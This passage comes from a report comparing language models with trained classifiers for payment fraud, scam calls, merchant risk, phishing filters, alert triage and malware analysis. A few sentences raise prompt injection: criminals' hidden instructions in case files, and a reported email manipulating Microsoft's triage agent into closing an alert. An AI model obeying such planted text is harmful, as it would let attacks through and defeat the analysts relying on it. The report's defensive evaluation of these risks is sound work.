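Many companies score these features with gradient-boosted decision trees, such as XGBoost or LightGBM. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the device is new or the amount is over $300, and the answers determine a number that raises or lowers the score. Engineers train the trees one after another, each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. To score a payment, the software adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the total into a probability of fraud.

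The payments company Ant International has a limit of 250 milliseconds to check a payment and make a decision, according to *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Fetching the history of the user, card and device takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and the company's newest model takes an average of 47 milliseconds to score the payment. Another system then combines the score with the company's rules and makes the decision.

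Payment companies also get many of their labels without paying anyone to write them. Cardholders dispute payments they didn't make, and the resulting refunds, called chargebacks, show which payments were fraudulent, though often weeks later. But according to the payment processor Stripe, card networks provide no labels for card testing, in which criminals try stolen card numbers to see which work. Stripe's engineers had to develop their own way to label it.

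### A threshold that moves with the payment

If a fraud causes a $400 loss and a wrong decline costs $50, the threshold formula gives 50/450, so the bank should decline the headphones purchase when the probability of fraud is above about 11%. In the table, the fraud loss varies while the cost of a wrong decline stays at $50.

| Loss if the payment is fraudulent | Decline above |
|---|---|
| $25 | 67% |
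| $400 | 11% |
| $4,000 | 1.2% |

For the $4,000 payment, the filter needs scores that reliably separate a 1% fraud risk from a 2% risk. The threshold for declining a payment varies less with its size if a wrong decline also costs more on larger purchases. A shop that loses 12.5% of the price whenever it turns away a good customer should decline at a fraud risk of 11%, whatever the amount.

Some companies limit the number of payments they block instead. Ant acts on the riskiest 0.5%, so only its model's ranking matters.

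### Chat models on tables of payments

Little published evidence shows how well chat models score payments. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, surveyed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation and found none with clear figures for time per decision, dollar cost per decision or calibration. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) describes the effectiveness of language models on real shopping transactions as unproven.

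In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025) wrote payments out as text and asked six open models to score each one for fraud from 1 to 5, counting 4 and 5 as fraud. They repeated the test with 20 similar past payments and their labels in the prompt. The table compares the best F1 score from any of the six models with the scores of XGBoost and TabM, a neural network for tabular data.

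| Dataset | Fraud rate | Chat model, payment only | Chat model, with past payments | XGBoost | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European card payments, 2013 | 0.17% | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| IEEE-CIS, real payments | 3.5% | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| ccFraud, simulated | 6.0% | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| PaySim, simulated | 0.13% | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The chat models were useless until they were given past payments. They then beat XGBoost on the two simulated datasets, but a trained model had the best score on all four datasets. Each test used only 8,000 payments, with about 14 frauds in the European data and 13 in PaySim. IEEE-CIS is the most informative row because it has real payments and about 280 frauds.

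Using past payments also requires much of the work that a chat model was supposed to save. The team needed a large labelled history to search, and it trained a tree-based classifier to choose which features to put in the prompt. On PaySim, the similar past payments were all fraudulent for 11 of the 13 frauds and all legitimate for the other two. Every chat model caught 11 of the 13 frauds (85%), the same number that a program would have caught by only counting those payments' labels.

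The models' explanations were less helpful than they looked. One fraudulent credit card payment was for about $12 and had a Gmail address. Without past payments to refer to, gpt-oss-20b scored it 2, on the grounds that small amounts are typical of legitimate purchases and Gmail is a reputable provider. When it was also given past payments, it scored the payment 4 and cited the small amount and the Gmail address as signs of fraud. An analyst could have found either explanation convincing.

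Speed is a bigger obstacle than money. The fastest model took just over a second per payment, four times Ant's limit for the whole process, and the slowest took 45 seconds. Tan and colleagues don't give a dollar cost, but gpt-oss-120b used about 2,000 tokens per IEEE-CIS payment when given examples, which would cost 0.2 cents at $1 per million tokens. If one payment in 1,000 is a $400 fraud, fraud costs an average of 40 cents per payment. The model would then pay for itself by preventing an extra 0.5% of those losses, as long as it didn't wrongly decline more payments.

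### Visa's test of newer models

Those six models are from 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test at Visa that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Visa doesn't disclose what kind of payment the models had to find, though it was probably fraud. The table shows the detection rate at the false-positive rate Visa uses in practice, which it also doesn't disclose.

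| Model | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Chat models, with no training on Visa's data | 0.0% |
| XGBoost | 6.5% |
| LightGBM | 8.1% |
| Visa's production model | 37.5% |
| VRLLM, a language model trained on Visa's data | 38.3% |
| Average of the production model's and VRLLM's scores | 45.9% |

GPT-6 Astra gave the target payments an average score of 0.26 and the others 0.09, so the zero doesn't mean that chat models couldn't distinguish them at all. Because of the expense, the team tested chat models on only 10,000 payments, about 9,000 of them harmless. If the false-positive rate Visa allows is below about 0.01%, a single harmless payment with the top score would produce a zero.

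Coarse scores make such a result more likely, because many payments can share the top score. The team asked for a number from 1 to 1,000, but GPT-6 Astra used only 266 different values and Claude Fable 5.1 used 114. OpenAI's Decisions API, which returns a probability directly, gave fewer than 50 different values.

XGBoost's result probably understates what tree-based models can do. Visa's data has more than 50 million merchants, and the team gave XGBoost each merchant's ID as an ordinary number, as if merchant 2,000 were twice merchant 1,000. A team that relied on trees would normally prepare the data better.

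VRLLM is a narrow classifier made by training Llama 3.2 1B, a small general model, on billions of labelled payments. Llama's language training still helps, because VRLLM can use the words in a merchant's name even if the merchant is new. On merchants missing from the training data, VRLLM kept 81.5% of its usual detection rate, compared with 68.0% for the production model.

That background may also have left VRLLM with a bias. The target class was about equally common among training payments of different sizes, yet the model scored larger ones as riskier. When the team raised only the amount on harmless payments, from the lowest band to the highest, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.61. Some of the altered payments may have been unrealistic, but an operator should check whether such a model declines too many large, legitimate purchases.

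VRLLM beat the production model by less than one percentage point, and Dou and colleagues don't report its response time. Averaging the two models' scores helped more, raising the detection rate by 7.6 points over VRLLM alone, because each model caught about 8% of the target payments that the other missed. This was an offline test, and Visa would have to run both models on every payment to get this gain.

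### Foundation models trained on payments

Payment companies have a third option, a large general model trained on transactions instead of conversation. Stripe announced one in 2025, trained on tens of billions of transactions, and said that it raised the detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. Stripe's figure is presumably a relative increase, so a rate of 50%, for example, would have become 82%.

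These payment models are based on the design of language models. A chat model learns by predicting the next word, and many payment models learn by predicting a cardholder's next transaction. Engineers then fine-tune the payment model on labels for fraud or another task. Stripe didn't know in advance whether this would work. Its head of applied machine learning, Gautam Kedia, pointed out that payments, like language, have sequence and structure, but they have fewer distinct tokens and fewer grammar-like rules, The Stack reports.

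Several other companies have built such models. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, which learned from 24 billion banking events, and Visa's TREASURE, which learned from six billion card transactions. According to *TREASURE* (2025), the model also uses signals from the payment network, such as the codes banks return when they decline a card.

Ant has published the best evidence that this approach works in live use. From June to October 2026, it randomly assigned payments to its new foundation model, an XGBoost model or an older neural network. For the first eight weeks, the models only scored payments. The 0.5% of payments that the foundation model ranked riskiest included 29.8% of the bad payments, compared with 16.5% for the older network and 7.4% for XGBoost.

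For the next ten weeks, each model's scores were used to block payments. Chargebacks on card payments, as a share of the money spent, were 28% lower with the foundation model than with XGBoost, or 26% lower after an adjustment for dates. Han and colleagues' headline figure is a 38% reduction in the loss rate, but it seems to include the weeks when no model was blocking payments, so 26–28% is the safer estimate. Ant stopped counting chargebacks 11 days after the test, so later disputes are missing for all three models. All these figures come from the company.

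The foundation model also needed fewer labels. For AlipayHK, a Hong Kong business with only 732 confirmed bad payments in its training data, Ant fine-tuned the model on a tenth of the labels. The model caught 27.8% of bad payments in the 0.5% of payments it ranked riskiest, while a model of the same design, trained on all the labels but without pretraining, caught 10.4%. Payment companies can therefore start quickly with few examples, one of the main advantages of a chat model, while using a model that answers in milliseconds.

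### Scam calls and suspicious shops

Scams often leave nothing unusual in the payment record, because the victim sends the money willingly from their own phone. The evidence is in the victim's conversation with the scammer, which language models can analyze.

Google's Scam Detection listens to calls on Android phones and warns the user about likely scams, such as a caller asking for payment in gift cards. It runs on the phone, so Google doesn't pay for computing on each call and the audio stays private. *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* reports that Google tested its small language model, Gemini Nano, on some phones and smaller machine-learning models on others. Gemini Nano did better, so Google expanded the test on phones that could run it. This is close to full replacement of the smaller models, but Google gives no error rates.

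Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* says Android protects users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. This self-reported figure covers every spam and scam defence on Android and, like Meta's scam figures, leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't measure how well the language model works.

Scam calls are easier to filter than fraudulent payments because they are much more common. Google says that more than half of Americans reported at least one scam call a day in 2024, and its filter ignores calls from the user's contacts. Suppose one in five of the remaining calls is a scam. If a filter catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 5% of other calls, 82% of the calls it flags will be scams. With the same error rates on payments, of which one in 1,000 is fraudulent, less than 2% of flagged payments would be fraudulent. A false alarm also does less harm on a call,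 since the user can ignore the warning.

Payment companies also use language models to check merchants. *SeqLLM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop on WeChat Pay that registered as a clothing seller but sold jade on livestreams and had buyers pay through a code sent in private chat. Its payments clustered at night and came from elderly people in many provinces. Neither the text nor the payment pattern was strong evidence on its own.

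WeChat Pay already had a fine-tuned DeepSeek model that read merchants' profiles and complaints. In a three-month trial, 92.0% of the merchants it flagged turned out to be risky. Adding each merchant's payments to the prompt as text lowered that share to 83.0%. The new model, SeqLLM, represents each payment with about nine special tokens and reached 97.5%. After launch, about 2% of the merchants it acted against appealed, compared with 12% for the older model. These figures come from the company and partly depend on WeChat Pay's existing risk system, which helped determine which merchants counted as risky.

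A small version of SeqLLM scans about 50 million merchants a day and passes about 200,000 of them (0.4%) to a larger version. The small version passed on 91% of the merchants later confirmed as risky.

### Investigating alerts

After a model flags a payment or customer, an investigator gathers account records, checks other sources and writes a report. Language models can do much of this work, and there is usually enough time to run them. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes a system that plans an investigation of a suspicious card payment, collects the evidence, analyses it and writes the report.

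Companies report that similar systems save time. *Production-grade AI agents for financial compliance* (Phillippi and Cui, 2026) reports that AI agents at Stripe reduced the time people spent on compliance reviews by 26%, and that over 96% of the ratings the agents received were favourable. People still make the final decisions there. The Omaha bank FNBO says that agents halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

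Savings of that size easily cover the cost of the model. If a review takes 20 minutes at $20 an hour, it costs $6.67, and cutting that by 26% saves $1.73. An agent that used 100,000 tokens per review at $1 per million would cost 10 cents.

AWS's *How Amazon uses AI agents to support compliance screening of billions of transactions per day* describes a pipeline in which traditional machine learning removes weak matches and agents investigate the rest. The agents replace human reviewers, not the traditional models, and people step in only in rare cases, such as when an agent can't reach a conclusion.

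None of these figures shows that the decisions are better. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether an investigating agent improves on the underlying classifier's verdict. A reviewer may also work faster by trusting a summary that is wrong. A company could test this by withholding the summary on a random share of alerts and comparing how often reviewers are right with and without it. The test should also include attacks, because case files can contain text written by criminals. Gabani cites a competition in which all 13 leading models were vulnerable to hidden instructions, with 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeding.

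### The five premises applied to payments

| Premise | Scoring payments | Reading text about them |
|---|---|---|
| Rules change faster than retraining | Weak, because chargebacks supply labels and foundation models need fewer of them | Plausible, because scammers can change their story overnight |
| Acceptable cost per decision | Fails on speed rather than money | Holds |
| Fewer specialists | Fails, because useful scores still require training on payment data | Holds for investigators' time, less clearly for engineers |
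| No more mistakes | Fails in the tests by Tan and colleagues and by Visa | Likely for scam calls, unproven for investigations |
| Control over remaining mistakes | Fails, because the scores are too coarse for a moving threshold | Holds best where a person makes the decision |

A payment company should therefore keep a trained model for scoring and use language models where the evidence is text. The scoring can still benefit from what a language model has learned. WeChat Pay copied SeqLLM's numerical representations of payments into its existing fraud detector without changing the rest of the detector. In a three-month test with randomly assigned users, precision among the riskiest 0.01% of transactions rose by 26.8 percentage points, and the language model didn't have to run during a payment.

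## Phishing, malware and security alerts

Security teams, like payment companies, have some evidence that is text and a lot that isn't. Suppose the bookkeeper at a furniture company gets an email that appears to come from a timber supplier. It says the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number for this month's invoice. A real supplier might send the same words, so a filter that is given only the message text has little evidence to judge it by. The sender's domain, which is six days old and differs from the supplier's by one letter, is better evidence.

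### The layers of an email filter

Email filters look for such evidence in layers. The table roughly follows Microsoft's description of Defender for Office 365, its email security product.

| Layer | What it does | Could a chat model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender reputation | Blocks servers and domains known for bad mail | No, the evidence comes from other people's mail |
| Authentication | Checks that the server may send mail for the domain and that the digital signature is valid | No, a lookup and a calculation give an exact answer |
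| Past contacts | Looks for strangers posing as people the user writes to | Partly, if it receives the user's past mail |
| Links and attachments | Compares them with known threats and opens suspicious ones on an isolated system | Partly, it can read a web page that other software has opened |
| Text classifier | Scores the wording, headers and links | Yes |
| Checks after delivery | Rechecks links when users click and removes mail that turns out to be malicious | Mostly no |
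| User reports and analysts | Investigate what got through | Partly |

A chat model receives signals from the other layers only if software adds them to the prompt. A line such as "sender's domain registered six days ago" would help with the supplier's email, but the operator still has to run the layer that provides this information. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) adds the user's past legitimate emails and the reputation of any links to the prompt, because chat models used alone often flag too much legitimate mail.

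Delay and false alarms do less harm once a user has reported an email. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a company that sent reported mail through a second filter with more aggressive settings and slower checks, such as following links. A chat model is easier to use at this second stage than as a filter for all incoming mail.

### Ten million messages a day

Suppose an email provider handles 10 million legitimate messages a day. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly hold 1,000 of them, and one with a rate of 0.1% would hold 10,000. Some of the extra 9,000 will be job offers and flight changes. Having people check them at 20 cents each would cost $1,800 a day and let strangers read private mail.

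Established filters seem to make few such mistakes. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026), an independent test of complete products, Bluepex Mail Security caught 99.87% of phishing emails and flagged no legitimate emails. Rspamd, an established open-source filter, did less well in the 2025 edition, catching 91.0% of spam with a false-positive rate of 0.16%.

Even these tests are too small to confirm a false-positive rate of 0.01%. In a December test by Virus Bulletin (2025), one product wrongly flagged four legitimate emails, a rate of 0.38%, so the sample had only about 1,050 legitimate emails. A test would need about 30,000, with none wrongly flagged, to show that the rate is below 0.01%.

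### Prompted models against trained ones

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned small language model (BERT) with two prompted chat models. The study used 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 bad ones, and aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 1%. In the full collection, 71% of the bad emails were spam rather than phishing.

Each threshold was set in two ways. The usual method chooses it using a separate set of labelled emails. The other, conformal calibration, compares each new email's score with those of 2,000 legitimate emails and flags the new email only if fewer than 20 of them scored at least as high. The table gives the share of bad mail caught, then the share of legitimate mail flagged.

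| | Usual threshold | Conformal calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 99.6% / 0.8% | 99.5% / 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 93.8% / 4.0% | 87.5% / 0.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 88.7% / 1.5% | 56.4% / 0.1% |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell so far because it returned only ten different scores, compared with BERT's 1,176, leaving no intermediate threshold to choose. Averaging three GPT-4o runs produced 105 different scores and a detection rate of 73.2%, with 0.5% of legitimate mail flagged, but tripled the cost.

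BERT was clearly the best of the three, though it would still wrongly hold 0.6% of messages, or 60,000 of the provider's 10 million. The test may also overstate its lead. A simple program could tell which public collection an email came from 97.7% of the time, and some of the collections contain only phishing, so BERT may have partly learned to recognize the collections. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are well behind the chat models of late 2026.

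*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) tested newer models on 1,500 emails, about half of them phishing, and measured cost. Jev is the typed decision model described earlier.

| | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 emails | Seconds per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 79.7% | $0.015 | 0.58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 78.9% | $0.093 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.2% | $0.032 | 1.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8% | $0.102 | 1.31 |

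At these prices, even Llama would cost only about $1,000 a day for 10 million emails. The error rates are a bigger obstacle. Jev caught 98.0% of the phishing emails, but its precision of 71.4% implies that it flagged 38% of the legitimate ones.

However, the models received only each email's sender, subject line and a few facts such as its length and number of spelling mistakes, not its text. The dataset also doesn't record how its author assigned the labels. This makes the study weak evidence about accuracy. Full emails would also cost more to process. The Nemotron cost is puzzling, since the team used an endpoint marked as free.

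Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, gave models the text of emails. A language model had written most of their 23,100 emails as variations on real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 33 phishing emails as legitimate and 398 legitimate emails as phishing. Qwen2.5-72B erred more often in the other direction, classifying 1,190 phishing emails as legitimate and 29 legitimate emails as phishing.

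When the prompt also included the sender, links and attachment names, Gemini's false alarms fell from 398 to 215. This fits the case for layers, but the improvement is probably exaggerated. A language model had invented many of the links. Its instructions were to use deceptive domains in phishing emails and allowed real ones in legitimate emails, so the added details partly revealed which emails were phishing.

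Detection rates alone can be misleading. On one dataset in *Can MLLMs Detect Phishing?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 1.0% of phishing emails and GPT-5 missed 71.5%. But each model's accuracy and miss rate add up to 100%, which suggests that the dataset contained only phishing, in which case a filter that flagged every email would have scored perfectly.

Gmail uses a language model that Google trained on phishing, malware and spam, so it is closer to a guard model than to a chat model with a prompt. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, the model blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as many user reports each day. Google doesn't say how much legitimate mail the model blocks.

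### Old mail and new attacks

Toth and colleagues point out that most public collections of test emails date from before 2010. Chat models are trained on internet text that may include these emails and even their labels. This overlap, called contamination, can inflate scores because a model may recall an email from training instead of classifying it by its content. The collections that Bista and colleagues used date from 2003 to 2022, before either chat model came out. Claude and GPT-4o scored lower than BERT even though they may have had this advantage. BERT had a different advantage because it was trained on other emails from the same collections.

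The work by Toth and colleagues shows some sign of contamination. Qwen did much worse on 300 emails from private inboxes than on public ones, while Gemini did about equally well on both. The private emails may just have been harder for Qwen. Old labels can also be wrong. One email labeled as phishing, which Gemini cleared, turned out to be a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

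An operator can avoid contamination by testing on private mail that arrived after the model's training data ends. A trained classifier also needs a test on mail from a new source. *AURA* (Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun, 2026) describes a filter that combines a link classifier with a small language model. The filter's F1 score was 0.986 on mail like its training data, but 0.950 and 0.944 on two collections not used in its training.

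Even a clean test goes out of date, because attackers adapt their messages to the filter. They have little reason to keep sending messages it blocks, so the mix shifts towards those that get through. Suppose a filter catches 99% of familiar attacks and 60% of new ones. It would score 99% on last year's attacks, but just under 80% on today's if half of them are new.

Language models make it easier to write new versions of phishing emails. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten academic and industrial filters, and nine did worse on AI-written phishing than on human-written phishing. Of these, the filter that did best on human-written emails scored 0.78 on them and 0.53 on the AI-written ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The two sets of emails also differed in other ways, so AI authorship may not explain the whole drop. But *Phishing Detection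 in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) also found that every model it tested did worse on phishing emails after a language model had reworded them.

With a prompted model, staff can describe a new scam on the day it appears, though the model is also open to prompt injection.

### Alert triage

A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks. Software raises an alert when, for example, someone logs in from two countries within an hour, and an analyst decides whether to close it or investigate. *CORTEX* (2025) reports that these teams often get tens of thousands of alerts a day and cites estimates that 40–45% are false positives. The share that needs no action may be larger. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) says it is the vast majority of alerts.

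In triage, a chat model mostly takes over analysts' work, and the detection software stays in place. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) calls the usual delay of 3 to 5 seconds per alert prohibitive for real-time work. That judgment seems too strong if the alternative is a queue for a human analyst. At five seconds each, 20,000 alerts take about 28 hours, so two copies of the model could process that many in a day.

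Finding the evidence may be harder than judging it. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, an earlier benchmark gave the model a file to analyse along with each alert. The paper's own benchmark supplies only the alert, so the model has to search the organization's security logs, as an analyst would.

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, reports that language models applied directly to alerts still don't meet operational requirements. The paper's system uses analysts' decisions to revise the model's written instructions. It first requires the model to catch every high-risk alert in a development set, then tries to close more false alarms. That order is sensible, though a perfect score on a small set can't rule out missed attacks.

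### Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, now called the Security Alert Triage Agent, handles emails that employees report as suspicious. Microsoft's documentation describes the process:

1. An employee reports an email, which creates an alert.
2. The agent assigns the alert to itself and examines the evidence.
3. If it judges the email harmless, it marks the alert as a false positive and closes it.
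4. If it judges the email malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst.
5. In both cases it records an explanation and a diagram of its steps.
6. An analyst who disagrees can change the verdict and write a correction. Once the analyst approves it, the agent applies it to similar emails.

An attacker might use a reported email to manipulate the agent into closing the alert. Microsoft recommends giving the agent only the permissions it needs, which would limit any further damage.

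In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the agent for Microsoft with 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order but didn't know that AI was involved.

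Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono attributes 83% of this gain to skipping the emails that the agent had judged harmless. But the analysts did review those emails in the trial, so the figure is a calculation of what would have happened if the agent had closed them.

The figure also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. It made none on the 93 emails, but its precision and detection rate were about 80% in Microsoft's measurements on larger samples. At that accuracy the gain falls to 5.0 times, or 3.1 times if a fifth of reported emails are malicious.

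Suppose a company gets 1,000 reported emails a week, 120 of them malicious. Analysts working alone caught 79% of malicious emails in the trial, so they would find about 95. An agent with an 80% detection rate would miss 24 of the 120 and close them before an analyst saw them. Analysts confirmed 88% of the malicious emails that the agent had correctly flagged, so they would find about 84 of the remaining 96.

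Bono reports no loss of protection because the difference, 4 percentage points after adjusting for experience, could be due to chance, but that doesn't rule out a loss. The agent did reduce false alarms. Of the emails that analysts called malicious, 58% were harmless when the analysts worked alone, compared with 12% when they used an agent with 80% accuracy.

Analysts who saw the agent wrongly call a malicious email harmless missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working alone. Bono takes this as a reason not to have analysts review the alerts the agent closes. It is also a good reason to have them recheck a random sample without seeing the agent's verdicts.

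Pinkston (2025) announced the agent's general release in *Microsoft Ignite 2025* and wrote that it "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". That figure is per minute, while the analysts' detection rate rose from 79% to 88%. There seems to be no published independent evaluation. Pinkston also announced that language models would reduce the manual grading of suspicious emails that customers send to Microsoft, but gave no error rates. This is another case of replacing human review.

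### Suspicious files

Language models can also examine software. Microsoft's Project Ire is a prototype agent that takes a program apart to determine whether it is malicious, a job that normally requires an expert. The table covers two tests. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes one on Windows drivers, and Help Net Security's *Project Ire* describes a harder one on nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems couldn't classify.

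| | Windows drivers | Unclassified files |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 83% | 26% |
| Harmless files flagged | 2% | 4% |
| Precision | 98% | 89% |

The malicious drivers in the first test came from a public database, so the model may have done better because it had seen them in training. None of the files in the second test were in the training data, according to ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent*. Those files were also harder, which could explain the drop in performance even if the model had not seen the first set in training.

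The 89% precision depends on an unusually high share of malicious files. The other two figures imply that about 55% of the unclassified files were malicious. If only 1% were, about 6% of the files that Project Ire flagged would be malicious. Project Ire could still be useful for a backlog that no expert has reviewed. But it missed roughly 1,600 malicious files in this backlog, so experts can't treat the files it clears as safe.
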